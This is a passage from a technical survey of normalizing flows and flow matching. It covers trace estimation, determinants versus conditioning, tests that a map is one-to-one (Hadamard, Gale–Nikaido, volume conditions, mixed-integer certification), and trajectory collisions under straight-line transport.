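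Averages over a data set are much more reliable. Grathwohl and colleagues used the random trace estimate in training and the exact trace for test results, except on two image data sets where the exact trace took too much computation. On those, they found that the estimator added a variance of less than 0.0001 to the validation log-likelihood. Jagwani and colleagues obtained 3.403 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 with one probe and 3.402 with two. The errors of 2,048 images largely cancel in the mean, and dividing by 3,072 dimensions shrinks the remaining error. A precise benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the density computed for any single image is precise.

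*FFJORD* keeps the probe fixed throughout each solve, so the solver integrates a deterministic equation. The log-density estimate remains unbiased, but if A changes slowly along the trajectory, the errors at successive moments tend to have the same sign and add up.

Importance weights need the density itself, not its logarithm, so even an unbiased estimate of the log-density gives biased weights. If the estimated log-density is too high by 1 half the time and too low by 1 otherwise, the estimated density is 2.72 or 0.37 times the true one, and 1.54 times on average. *Boltzmann Generators for Condensed Matter via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) corrects the weights with the measured variance of the trace estimate, which removes the bias if the errors are Gaussian. The noise remains, and with few probes it lowers the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that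 would give equally precise estimates. With enough probes, the effective sample size matched the one from exact divergences.

Some architectures make the exact trace fast to compute, so they don't need random estimates. *Neural Networks with Cheap Differential Operators* (2019) builds such networks and argues that an unbiased log-density alone has limited uses. Onken and colleagues make the velocity field the gradient of a network with a simple form and derive a formula for its trace that takes on the order of d operations. Their model's validation loss fell faster than that of an identical model that used random estimates. A narrow hidden layer also helps, because if the network first maps the d coordinates to H and then back, the trace of the d × d matrix equals that of an H × H matrix, which takes only H passes to compute exactly.

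### What the determinant hides

An exact determinant still says little about how accurately we can invert the map. The Jacobian matrix turns a tiny sphere around x₀ into an ellipsoid, and the factors by which it stretches the sphere along the ellipsoid's axes are its singular values, σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. The size of the determinant is their product, so

log |det J| = log σ₁ + … + log σ_d.

Large and small singular values can cancel in this sum. For example, the velocity field (10x, −10y) has zero divergence, so its flow map has determinant 1. But over one unit of time, the map stretches the first axis by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 and shrinks the second by the same factor. Inverting the map turns an error of 0.0001 in the second coordinate of the output into an error of 2.2 in the noise point. The condition number σ₁/σ_d, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, is about 5 × 10⁸.

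The field −0.347x, acting on 1,000 coordinates for one unit of time, multiplies each of them by about 0.707. The determinant is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. This is another reason to store the log-determinant, here −347, instead. But the condition number is 1, and the inverse magnifies errors by a factor of only 1.41. In high dimension, a determinant near zero may therefore reflect only a mild, uniform contraction.

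If the noise is uniform on a unit cube, the determinant cannot distinguish good maps from bad ones. The noise density is 1, so the change-of-variables formula forces |det J| = 1/p₁(y), and every one-to-one map that produces the same output density has the same determinant at a given output point. For example, a field with zero divergence can stir a square indefinitely without changing a uniform density. The determinant stays at 1 even as neighbouring points move apart. *Jacobian Determinant of Normalizing Flows* (Liao and He, 2021) gives the general form of this argument.

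The integral of the Lipschitz constant does control the singular values. Applied to two very close points, Grönwall's inequality gives

exp(−∫L dt) ≤ σ_d ≤ σ₁ ≤ exp(∫L dt),

so the condition number is at most exp(2∫L dt). The field (10x, −10y), with L = 10, reaches both bounds. The corresponding bounds on the determinant are exp(±d∫L dt), which in high dimension are too wide to be of use. If ∫L dt = 0.1 and d = 3,072, all singular values lie between 0.90 and 1.11, while the determinant may be anywhere from e⁻³⁰⁷ to e³⁰⁷. Rudolph gives a separate bound on the change of volume that depends only on the divergence. In the other direction, the determinant tells us only that σ_d is at most |det J| to the power 1/d, and σ₁ at least that.

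Trained networks can also have an exact inverse formula that fails numerically. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, in which each layer has such a formula. The mean reconstruction error was 0.00006 on CIFAR-10 images, but the reconstruction overflowed to infinity for every image of uniform random noise and for 39 percent of photographs from another collection, tinyImageNet. Glow's layers can multiply coordinates by factors close to zero, and each such layer further shrinks the Jacobian's smallest singular value. *i-RevNet* (2018) also found uneven singular values in an invertible image classifier. At one natural image, the 1,000 largest accounted for 80 percent of the sum of all the squared singular values, although the Jacobian has at least as many rows and columns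 as the image has coefficients.

A layer that preserves volume can still be ill-conditioned. The map (x, y) → (x, y + 100x) has determinant 1, but its singular values are about 100 and 0.01.

Likelihood training gives some protection against very small singular values. As Behrmann and colleagues point out, it rewards a large sum of log σᵢ for the map from data to noise, and because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, it penalizes very small values more strongly than it rewards large ones. This penalty applies only at the training data. The flow matching loss has no determinant term, so it has no such penalty.

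Anyone who reports a log-determinant as evidence about an inverse should therefore also report σ₁ and σ_d at a sample of points from the region of interest. In low dimensions, one can solve dJ/dt = AJ along with the trajectory and compute all singular values of J. In high dimensions, power iteration finds σ₁ without storing J. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by J and its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector converges to the direction J stretches most. The same procedure on the backward flow gives 1/σ_d.

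A single random perturbation is not enough. Suppose the inverse stretches one direction out of 3,072 by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged. A random direction then has a root-mean-square stretch of only 18.

### Maps with more than one preimage

A coarse solver or a few-step map may send several noise points to the same output. If a map F does so at y, the contributions of these points add up:

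p₁(y) = Σ p₀(x) / |det J(x)|, summed over all x with F(x) = y.

The points x are the preimages of y. The formula applies at almost every y, as long as the set where the determinant is zero has probability zero. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) observes that machine learning papers generally apply the change-of-variables formula only to one-to-one maps, although versions for other maps exist.

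Take standard Gaussian noise on a line and fold the line at 1, with F(x) = |x − 1|. The output 0.5 has two preimages, 0.5 and 1.5. The slope of F is −1 at the first and 1 at the second, so the determinant has size 1 at both. The Gaussian density is 0.352 at 0.5 and 0.130 at 1.5, so the output density is

p₁(0.5) = 0.352 + 0.130 = 0.482.

The usual formula keeps one term. With x = 0.5 it gives 0.352, which is 27 percent too low, and with x = 1.5 it gives 0.130, which is too low by a factor of 3.7. It can never overstate the density, because the missing terms are not negative. The size of the determinant gives no warning here, since it is 1 everywhere except at the fold, where the derivative does not exist. Its sign does change, but the absolute value in the formula removes the sign. (Whether a smooth map can have several preimages without any such change of sign is a separate question.)

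Because of this omission, the computed density doesn't integrate to 1. It integrates to 0.16, the probability that a Gaussian value exceeds 1, if we always choose the preimage to the right of the fold, and to 0.84 if we always choose the one to the left.

This suggests a way to count preimages by sampling. *Generalization of the Change of Variables Formula with Applications to Residual Flows* mentions versions of the formula that take the number of preimages into account. If N(y) is that number and q is any probability density on the output space, then

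∫ q(F(x)) |det J(x)| dx = ∫ q(y) N(y) dy.

Averaging q(F(x)) |det J(x)| / p₀(x) over sampled noise points x estimates the left side. A one-to-one and onto map gives 1. The folded line, with q(y) = e⁻ʸ for positive y, gives 2. The determinant must be that of the map the computer evaluates, not the exponential of the divergence integral. In high dimensions, a few samples can dominate the average, so the estimate may be too noisy to use. A result of 1 also doesn't prove that the map is one-to-one, because regions with no preimage can offset regions with two.

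## Decide whether a non-zero determinant makes the map one-to-one

A determinant that is never zero rules out folds in a smooth map, but it guarantees that the map is one-to-one only in one dimension. There, the slope is continuous and never zero, so it keeps one sign and the map either always rises or always falls. In two or more dimensions, a map can have a non-zero determinant everywhere and still send two points to the same place. The exact flow of a Lipschitz velocity field is invertible regardless, by the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem. But that theorem relies on exact trajectories, so it doesn't cover a network that maps noise directly to data or a solver that takes large steps. We need other conditions to show that those maps are one-to-one.

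### The inverse function theorem

Let F be a continuously differentiable map from an open region of d-dimensional space into the same space, and let A be its Jacobian matrix at a point a. If det A is not zero, F is one-to-one on some open neighbourhood of the point a and maps it onto an open neighbourhood of F(a). The inverse on that second neighbourhood is also continuously differentiable, and its Jacobian matrix at F(a) is A⁻¹. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives this form of the inverse function theorem, following Walter Rudin's textbook.

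The proof compares F with a linear map. Let G(x) = A⁻¹F(x), so that the Jacobian matrix of G at a is the identity. Because this matrix varies continuously, there is a small ball around a in which its difference from the identity stretches no vector by more than a factor of 1/2. Inside the ball, G(x) − x then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2, so

|G(x) − G(y)| ≥ |x − y| − ½|x − y| = ½|x − y|.

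The map therefore sends different points of the ball to different images. The ball can extend only as far as the Jacobian matrix stays close enough to A, and the argument does not show whether the map is one-to-one outside the ball.

The derivative must be continuous for a non-zero determinant at a point to guarantee that the map is one-to-one nearby. The function x + 2x² sin(1/x), set to 0 at x = 0, has slope 1 at zero. But its slope oscillates between about −1 and 3 arbitrarily close to zero, so the function is not one-to-one on any interval around zero.

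If the smallest singular value of A is s, and the Jacobian matrix changes by at most M per unit of distance, F is one-to-one on the ball of radius s/M around the point. F can still fail to be one-to-one on a region covered by such balls, because two points in different balls can have the same image.

### A map that wraps the plane around a point

Consider

F(x, y) = (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y),

which puts the image at distance eˣ from the origin, in the direction given by the angle y. The Jacobian matrix has the rows (eˣ cos y, −eˣ sin y) and (eˣ sin y, eˣ cos y), and its determinant is e²ˣ, which is positive everywhere. Adding 2π to y makes one full turn and leads back to the same image. Every output except the origin has infinitely many preimages, and the origin has none.

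Both singular values equal eˣ, so the condition number is 1 at every point, and the sign of the determinant never changes. The ball in the proof above can have a radius of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 around every point, and F is one-to-one on every open disc of radius π. So a map can be one-to-one on a neighbourhood of the same size around every point without being one-to-one globally.

To see what goes wrong, take two points p and q. The difference of their images is

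F(q) − F(p) = M(q − p),

where M is the average of the Jacobian matrix along the straight segment from p to q. Between (0, 0) and (0, 2π), the Jacobian matrix is a rotation that makes one complete turn. Each of these rotations has determinant 1, but their average is the zero matrix. Positive determinants do not survive averaging. The identity matrix of the plane and its negative both have determinant 1, and they average to zero.

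### A polynomial map with constant determinant

The determinant e²ˣ comes arbitrarily close to zero, so one might ask whether a constant determinant would prevent collisions. For polynomial maps, the Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a 1939 paper by Ott-Heinrich Keller, held that it would. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables, found with the company's AI system Claude Fable. The map sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), with

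u = (1 + xy)³ z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)² z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, but the map is not one-to-one because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

The collision is easy to check by hand. At (0, 0, −1/4) only the term z in u survives. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) we have xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

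u = −(1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) − 3(9/4)(1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Changing the signs of x and y leaves u unchanged and changes the signs of v and w. Since v and w are zero here, the third point has the same image.

Computing the determinant takes more algebra, except on the plane x = 0. There the Jacobian matrix has the rows (3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so its determinant is −2. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

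The failure does not depend on the determinant being negative. Negating one output makes the determinant +2, and multiplying u by −1/2 instead makes it 1. The map with determinant 1 preserves volume and orientation, and its log-determinant is 0 at every point, like the identity map's, but it still sends the three points to the same output. Ramos and colleagues also extend the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture remains open for two variables.

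The three points lie up to 6.7 from the origin, but rescaling the map brings them closer. For example, the map F(10p)/10 has the same constant determinant and sends three points within 0.7 of the origin to the same point. The value of the determinant therefore doesn't guarantee that a map is one-to-one within any particular radius.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao traces the collisions to the factoring of cubic polynomials. In the coordinates above, an output (u, v, w) corresponds to the cubic

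(w/2)s³ + s² + (v/2)s + u,

and an input corresponds to a way of writing this cubic as a linear factor times a quadratic one. The linear factor is xs + 1 + xy. A cubic with three different real roots has three such factorizations, depending on which root goes into the linear factor, so the output has three preimages. (A normalization fixes how the two factors share their scale.) A small change of the input cannot swap one root for another, so the map is locally one-to-one. For the output (−1/4, 0, 0), the cubic is s² − 1/4. The three linear factors are s − 1/2, −s − 1/2 and the constant 1, which stands for a root at infinity.

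When two real roots merge, two preimages disappear, although the determinant never reaches zero. They disappear by running off to infinity. For example, the inputs

(x, 1 − 1/x, −3/x + 5/x²)

have the images (1 + 1/x, 4 + 2/x, 0). As x grows, the inputs move away without limit while the images approach (1, 4, 0).

### Properness

A continuous map F of the whole space to itself is proper if |F(x)| goes to infinity whenever |x| does. By Hadamard's global inverse function theorem, a continuously differentiable map whose Jacobian determinant is nowhere zero is a diffeomorphism of the whole space exactly when it is proper. Alpöge's map has a non-zero constant determinant but is not one-to-one, so it is not proper. *On Hadamard's global inverse function theorem* (2013) quotes the mathematician William Gordon's remark that most people do not believe the theorem when they first see it.

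De Marco, Gorni and Zampieri give an elementary proof in *Global Inversion of Functions* (1994). If F(a) = F(b), then F maps any path from a to b to a loop. Because the space has no holes, we can shrink this loop to its starting point while keeping that point fixed. At each stage, the local inverses of F let us pull the loop back to a path from a to b. This could fail only if the pulled-back path ran off to infinity, which properness rules out because the loops stay in a bounded region. When the loop has shrunk to a single point, the pulled-back path must also be a single point, so a = b.

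A network's architecture often shows whether its map is proper. If F(x) = x + g(x) and g is bounded, then F is proper, because |F(x)| is at least |x| minus a constant. A smooth network with a skip connection from input to output and a tanh layer just before the final linear layer has this form, so only its determinant still needs checking. Without the skip connection, the same network has a bounded output, so it is neither proper nor onto.

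However, the determinant must be non-zero at every point. The map (x² − y², 2xy) is proper, and its determinant, 4(x² + y²), vanishes only at the origin, but the map is not one-to-one because p and −p have the same image. Evaluating the determinant at random points, even a billion of them, would almost certainly miss the zero and give only positive values.

### A bound on the inverse Jacobian

Properness is a statement about all ways of going to infinity, which can be hard to verify. *On a global implicit function theorem for locally Lipschitz maps* (2017) recommends the Hadamard–Lévy condition as easier to check, although it is only sufficient. In its simplest form it requires a number K such that, for all x,

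‖J(x)⁻¹‖ ≤ K,

where J(x) is the Jacobian matrix of F. In other words, the smallest singular value is at least 1/K everywhere. De Marco and colleagues show that the bound may also grow linearly with |x|.

Their proof constructs a flow of its own. Choose a point x₀ and let every other point move according to

dx/dt = −J(x)⁻¹ (F(x) − F(x₀)).

By the chain rule, the image F(x) then moves straight toward F(x₀), and its distance from F(x₀) shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. The bound on J⁻¹ limits the speed of x, so no trajectory escapes to infinity in finite time, and one can show that every trajectory converges to x₀. If two starting points have the same image, the images of their trajectories stay equal at all later times. F is one-to-one near x₀ by the inverse function theorem, so the two trajectories must coincide once both are close enough to x₀. Since trajectories are unique, the two starting points were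 the same.

The exact flow of a Lipschitz velocity field passes this test. By Grönwall's inequality, the smallest singular value of the flow map's Jacobian matrix is at least exp(−∫L dt), so ‖J⁻¹‖ is at most K = exp(∫L dt). If the integral is 5, K is about 148. The wrapping map fails because its ‖J⁻¹‖ is e⁻ˣ, which grows without bound as x → −∞.

A freely trained network that outputs F(x) directly may have no such K. Its loss may keep the singular values away from zero at the training points, but nothing does so elsewhere. On a bounded region, a large enough network with smooth activations can approximate the wrapping map and its derivatives as closely as we like. If the region includes a full turn, a close enough approximation has a positive determinant throughout the region but still maps some distinct points to the same output.

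Whether a map can have a positive determinant on the whole space and still not be one-to-one depends on the architecture. *Moonshine* (2026) describes an AI agent for mathematical research and reports the agent's "Neural Jacobian Conjecture". The conjecture states that a network with one layer of sigmoid units is one-to-one if its Jacobian determinant is positive everywhere. The paper restates the problem geometrically but does not prove the conjecture. A proof would not cover networks whose determinant is positive only on a bounded region, because they can imitate the wrapping map there.

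A lower bound on the determinant proves that F is invertible if F also has a Lipschitz constant. Suppose |det J| ≥ m > 0 everywhere, and no singular value exceeds S. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of all d singular values, so the smallest is at least m/Sᵈ⁻¹. This lower bound satisfies the Hadamard–Lévy condition, so F is a diffeomorphism. In 3,072 dimensions the bound may be far too small to guarantee accurate inversion, but any positive bound proves that the inverse exists. The argument does not apply to Alpöge's map because its singular values have no upper bound.

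ReLU networks have kinks, so the theorem for smooth maps does not apply to them. *Around Efimov's differential test for homeomorphism* (2020) reviews versions of Hadamard's theorem for non-smooth maps, including one that gives an explicit Lipschitz constant for the inverse.

### Conditions that survive averaging

Hadamard's theorem and the Hadamard–Lévy condition need information about the whole space. For a bounded region, we can use the formula F(q) − F(p) = M(q − p) again and look for conditions that keep M, the average Jacobian along the segment from p to q, invertible. The region must be convex so that it contains every such segment. *Characterizing injectivity of classes of maps via classes of matrices* (2019) gives the general principle that F is one-to-one on an open convex region if every weighted average of its Jacobian matrices there is invertible. Two familiar tests guarantee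 that these averages are invertible.

**Identity plus a contraction.** Let F(x) = x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant k below 1. Then

|F(x) − F(y)| ≥ (1 − k)|x − y|,

so F is one-to-one, and its inverse stretches distances by at most 1/(1 − k). This argument needs no derivatives, so it covers ReLU networks too. If g is defined on the whole space, F is also onto, and we can compute the preimage of y by repeating

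x ← y − g(x).

Each repetition multiplies the error by at most k. With k = 0.5, twenty repetitions reduce it by a factor of about a million.

If ∫L dt over a stretch of time is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the flow map over that stretch is the identity plus a map with Lipschitz constant below 1. The flow of any Lipschitz field is therefore a composition of such maps, even if the complete flow map is not itself of this form.

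Residual flows build the condition into every layer. *Normalizing flows for all-orders QED corrections in lattice field theory* (2026) uses a residual flow in a particle physics calculation and reports that the inverse iteration converged well in all runs. Convergence shows only that a given output has a preimage; the Lipschitz bound guarantees that there is just one.

**Positive definite symmetric part.** The symmetric part of J is (J + Jᵀ)/2. If it is positive definite, meaning that wᵀJw > 0 for every non-zero vector w, at every point of a convex region, then F is one-to-one there. To prove it, set w = q − p and average along the segment:

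w · (F(q) − F(p)) = wᵀMw > 0.

The images therefore differ. Moving a point in any direction moves its image at least slightly in the same direction. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) uses the corresponding condition with a negative definite symmetric part to prove that a map in its privacy analysis is a diffeomorphism from a bounded convex set onto its image.

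In practice, one computes the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part using only products of J and Jᵀ with vectors. If this eigenvalue is at least α > 0 throughout the region, the inverse stretches distances by a factor of at most 1/α. But many one-to-one maps fail the test. For the wrapping map, the symmetric part is eˣ cos y times the identity, so the test certifies only the strip |y| < π/2, although the map is one-to-one on |y| < π. A rotation by 90 degrees also fails, because its symmetric part is zero. *Injectivity and the Law of Demand* (2019) recounts a weaker condition that covers this rotation. A map on an open convex domain is one-to-one if the symmetric part has no negative eigenvalues and J is invertible everywhere.

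### The Gale–Nikaido condition

The economists David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido published the symmetric-part theorem in 1965, together with a different condition for rectangular regions. F is one-to-one on a rectangular region if its Jacobian matrix is a P-matrix at every point there, meaning that all the matrix's principal minors are positive. A principal minor is the determinant of a submatrix that keeps the same rows and columns, for example rows 1 and 3 and columns 1 and 3. In two dimensions, a P-matrix is one whose diagonal entries and determinant are all positive.

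Averaging cannot prove this. The matrices with rows (1, 10), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (10, 1) are both P-matrices, but their average has determinant −24. *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) outlines a proof by Gale and Nikaido that uses inequalities instead. Gale and Nikaido show that if q ≥ p and F(q) ≤ F(p) in every coordinate, then q = p. If two points have the same image, we can make them satisfy these inequalities by flipping the signs of some coordinates, the same ones in the input and the output. The flips turn a rectangle into a rectangle and a P-matrix into a P-matrix, so the result still applies.

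Every matrix with a positive definite symmetric part is a P-matrix, so the Gale–Nikaido condition accepts more matrices than the symmetric-part test. The symmetric-part test, however, accepts more shapes of region. For example, the Jacobian matrix of the shear (x, y) → (x, y + 100x) is a P-matrix because all its principal minors are 1, but its symmetric part has eigenvalues 51 and −49. Any triangular Jacobian matrix with a positive diagonal, a form that many older normalizing flows use, is also a P-matrix.

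A d × d matrix has 2ᵈ − 1 principal minors, about a million for d = 20, so nobody can check them one by one for an image model. As a shortcut, *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) proves that a matrix with positive entries is a P-matrix if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the other entries in its row. Knowing that the inverse exists also doesn't tell us how to compute it. *Uniqueness criteria in multi-energy CT* (2020), which applies the P-matrix condition to X-ray imaging, found no algorithm in the literature guaranteed to converge to the inverse under that condition.

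### Comparing volumes

Philippe Ciarlet and Jindřich Nečas needed a condition for elastic materials, which can bend but cannot occupy the same space twice. Let Ω be a bounded region on which F has a positive determinant. They required

∫_Ω det J(x) dx ≤ volume of F(Ω).

The integral adds up the volumes of the images of all small pieces of Ω, so it counts a region of the image twice if F covers it twice. It is never smaller than the volume of the image, and the two are equal only if almost every image point has one preimage. For a continuously differentiable map, equality rules out collisions altogether, as *Weak lower semicontinuity of integral functionals and applications* (2016) reports. If two points shared an image, the inverse function theorem would give them disjoint neighbourhoods whose images both surround the shared image point, and those images would overlap in a region of positive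 volume.

The wrapping map has determinant e²ˣ. Over the rectangle where x runs from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 2π, the determinant integrates to π(e² − 1) ≈ 20.1. The image is the ring between radius 1 and radius e, whose area is also 20.1, so the map is one-to-one inside the rectangle. If y runs to 4π instead, the integral doubles to 40.1 but the ring stays the same, because the map covers it twice.

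Even when equality holds, a map with kinks can have exceptional points with several preimages. *Quasiconvexity at the boundary and the nucleation of austenite* (2014) rules out such points for maps with bounded distortion, which limits how unevenly the map stretches space in different directions.

The volume of the image is hard to measure when the dimension d is large. In two or three dimensions, we can divide the output space into small cells and count those that contain an image point, but the number of cells grows exponentially with d. We need an independent measurement like this because computing the volume from the determinant would count overlapping regions more than once.

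### Training with a determinant penalty

Some authors train an unrestricted network as a normalizing flow and rely on the loss to keep it invertible. Assheton (2026), in *Likelihood-free inference with nuisance parameters through normalizing flows*, does this for statistical tests, with a network that maps data to Gaussian noise. The likelihood formula contains |j|, the size of the Jacobian determinant j. Assheton replaces it with

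max(j, ε σ(j)), where σ(j) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʲ) and ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

A positive determinant enters the loss as usual. A determinant of −1, which would normally add nothing to the loss, now adds about 24, and the gradient of σ pushes it back toward positive values. Assheton can compute exact determinants because the problems have few dimensions. The networks train in a few hours on a laptop.

The penalty discourages folds, because one side of a fold has a negative determinant, but it has no effect on a network that behaves like the wrapping map. Assheton concedes that the method targets only a local diffeomorphism and could produce a faulty flow by "wrapping coordinates around a circular path back onto themselves". The penalty also acts only at the training samples, so small regions with a negative determinant can remain between them.

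Assheton suggests free-form flows as a possible remedy. These train a second network G to reconstruct the input, which directly addresses collisions between distant points. If |G(F(x)) − x| ≤ δ for every x in a region, two points of the region with the same image are at most 2δ apart, because G returns the same reconstruction for both. As with the determinant, measuring the error on samples does not prove the bound for the whole region.

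### Formal certification

To exclude collisions without relying on samples, one can search for the worst pair of points. In *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) pose the problem

maximize |x − y| subject to F(x) = F(y), with x and y in a given box.

The map is one-to-one on the box exactly when the maximum is zero. Otherwise, the solution gives two different points that F sends to the same output. Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and F is linear once we know which units are on. We can represent each unit's state with a binary variable, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. Standard software can solve it exactly by branching on the variables and discarding branches that cannot improve the result. Repeating the search with different box sizes gives the largest box around a chosen centre on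 which F is one-to-one.

Cui and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of 32 units to predict an oscillator's state 0.2 time units ahead. The training data came from the square between −3 and 3, and they certified the network as one-to-one on the slightly larger square between −3.08 and 3.08. The program for a network of this size has 132 integer variables, and in the worst case each additional variable doubles the search. They tested only maps in one or two dimensions and left larger networks and smooth activations to future work.

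Their paper also asserts that a map is globally invertible if its determinant is never zero. The wrapping map disproves this, but the certificates remain valid, because the program compares pairs of points and does not use the determinant.

Later results in complexity theory suggest that no exact method will scale to all large networks. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) studies a single ReLU layer. Such a layer is one-to-one if, in every region where the same units are on, the weight vectors of those units span all d input dimensions. Deciding whether this holds is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The paper's algorithm takes time proportional to (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the size of the layer. The first factor is 9 for d = 2, about 26 billion for d = 10, and a number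 with more than 10,000 digits for a CIFAR-10 image.

For networks with one hidden layer, the running time can be kept to a factor that depends on the dimension times a fixed polynomial in the network's size. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can achieve this for networks with two or more hidden layers. This is a worst-case result about deciding exactly whether a network with arbitrary weights is one-to-one. One can still train a network to satisfy a stricter condition, such as being the identity plus a contraction, and verify that condition with an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant.

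## Tell harmful trajectory crossings from harmless ones

A flow map stops being invertible only when two trajectories collide, meaning they are at the same place at the same time. If the map sends two noise points to the same output, their trajectories collide at time 1. Papers on flow matching use "crossing" more loosely, for lines that overlap in a plot and for intersections between the straight paths used in training, but neither makes the flow map less invertible.

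### Crossings in a plot, in training and in the flow

Suppose every point of the plane moves right at speed 1 until t = 1/2 and then up at speed 1. A point that starts at (0, 0) passes (0.25, 0) at t = 0.25, while moving right. A point that starts at (−0.25, −0.25) passes the same place at t = 0.75, while moving up. The two paths cross at a right angle, but the flow map is still invertible because it shifts every point by (0.5, 0.5) by t = 1, and the inverse shifts it back. If the velocity field does not depend on time, paths can't cross this way, because all points that pass through the same place follow the same curve from there. Plots of image models can also show crossings that don't exist, because they show only two coordinates out of thousands, and points that agree in those two may differ in the rest.

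The conditional paths of flow matching do cross at the same place and time, but they are not trajectories of the flow. Take noise and data that are both standard Gaussian, with independent pairing. Paths in every direction run through every place between times 0 and 1. Their average velocity at z is

u(z, t) = (2t − 1)z / (t² + (1 − t)²),

a special case of a formula in which Hertrich, Chambolle and Delon (2025), in *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport*, cover all Gaussian pairs. The trajectories are

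x(t) = x₀ √(t² + (1 − t)²).

The flow's trajectories move toward the origin until t = 1/2, when they are at 71 percent of their starting distance from it, and then return to where they began. The flow map is therefore the identity, although almost none of the training paths end where they started. *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022), which introduced this kind of training under the name rectified flow, describes the effect as rewiring. Where two training paths intersect, the flow's trajectories turn away from each other instead of crossing.

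*Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (2026) points out that the average velocity at a crossing may lead toward a nearly empty region between two clusters of data. The exact flow of u still has the right distribution, so blurred samples must come from solver errors due to large steps or from network errors. Crossings make both kinds of error more likely. Jiang, He and Chen (2026), in *Smoother Flow Matching via Contrastive Trajectory Repulsion*, argue that conflicting velocities at nearby points give the target field a large local Lipschitz constant, making the field hard for a network to fit and for a coarse solver to follow.

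*A Lagrangian View of Flow Matching* (2026) gives a small example with data in two clusters, at −1 and 1. Trajectories that start from noise at −2 or 2 are nearly straight. For trajectories that start near the middle, a measure of drift between consecutive network outputs stays orders of magnitude larger and peaks roughly between t = 0.5 and t = 0.8.

Neighbouring trajectories can come very close in such places without meeting. *Divergence-Suppressing Couplings for Rectified Flow* (2026) accordingly treats the compression of neighbouring trajectories as a separate problem from the crossing of training paths. For the exact flow to have a collision, uniqueness must fail. (Large solver steps can make computed trajectories collide even if the exact ones don't.)

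### When straight-line motion collides

Now let each noise point x travel at constant speed along the straight line to a fixed target T(x). At time t it has reached

Hₜ(x) = (1 − t)x + tT(x),

which Pham, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Setting Things Straight*, call the chord map. Two points x and y collide at time t if Hₜ(x) = Hₜ(y), or

T(x) − T(y) = −((1 − t)/t)(x − y).

The arrow from one target to the other must therefore point exactly opposite to the arrow between the starting points. If the length of the arrow has changed by a factor m, the collision happens at

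t = 1/(1 + m).

The points meet at t = 1/2 when m = 1, at t = 1/4 when m = 3, and at t = 3/4 when m = 1/3.

For two very close points, T(x) − T(y) is approximately DT(x − y), where DT is the Jacobian matrix of T. T reverses the arrow between them if that arrow is an eigenvector of DT with a negative eigenvalue −m. The Jacobian matrix of the chord map, (1 − t)I + tDT, multiplies this eigenvector by 1 − t − tm, which is zero at t = 1/(1 + m), so the matrix is singular at that time. Positive and non-real eigenvalues never make it singular. If the symmetric part of DT is positive definite everywhere on a convex region, so is the symmetric part of the chord map's Jacobian at every time from 0 to 1, and no two points of the region collide, however far apart they are.

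The map T(x) = −x in the plane shows why checking the endpoints isn't enough. Its chord map is (1 − 2t)x, with Jacobian determinant (1 − 2t)². At t = 0 and t = 1, the determinant is 1 and the chord map is one-to-one, but at t = 1/2 the determinant is 0 and the map sends the whole plane to the origin.

The velocity field reveals the problem. A point at z at time t started at x = z/(1 − 2t) and moves with velocity −2x, so

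v(z, t) = −2z/(1 − 2t).

The Lipschitz constant is 20 at t = 0.45 and 2,000 at t = 0.4995, and its integral up to t = 1/2 is infinite, so the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem guarantees unique trajectories only before the collision. After t = 1/2 the points leave the origin in all directions, and the velocity field does not determine which point takes which direction.

The straight lines cause the collision here. In the plane, the map (x, y) ↦ (−x, −y) is a half turn, and the field (−πy, πx) produces it in unit time by rotating every point about the origin at constant angular speed. This field has Lipschitz constant π, and no two points ever meet.

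A quarter turn, T(x, y) = (−y, x), has eigenvalues i and −i. The determinant of its chord map is (1 − t)² + t², which never drops below 1/2, so the map stays invertible throughout the straight-line motion. In general, a turn by θ multiplies all distances at t = 1/2 by cos(θ/2), and the Lipschitz constant of the velocity field at that time is 2 tan(θ/2).

| Angle of turn | Distances at t = 1/2, relative to the start | Lipschitz constant at t = 1/2 |
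|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.71 | 2 |
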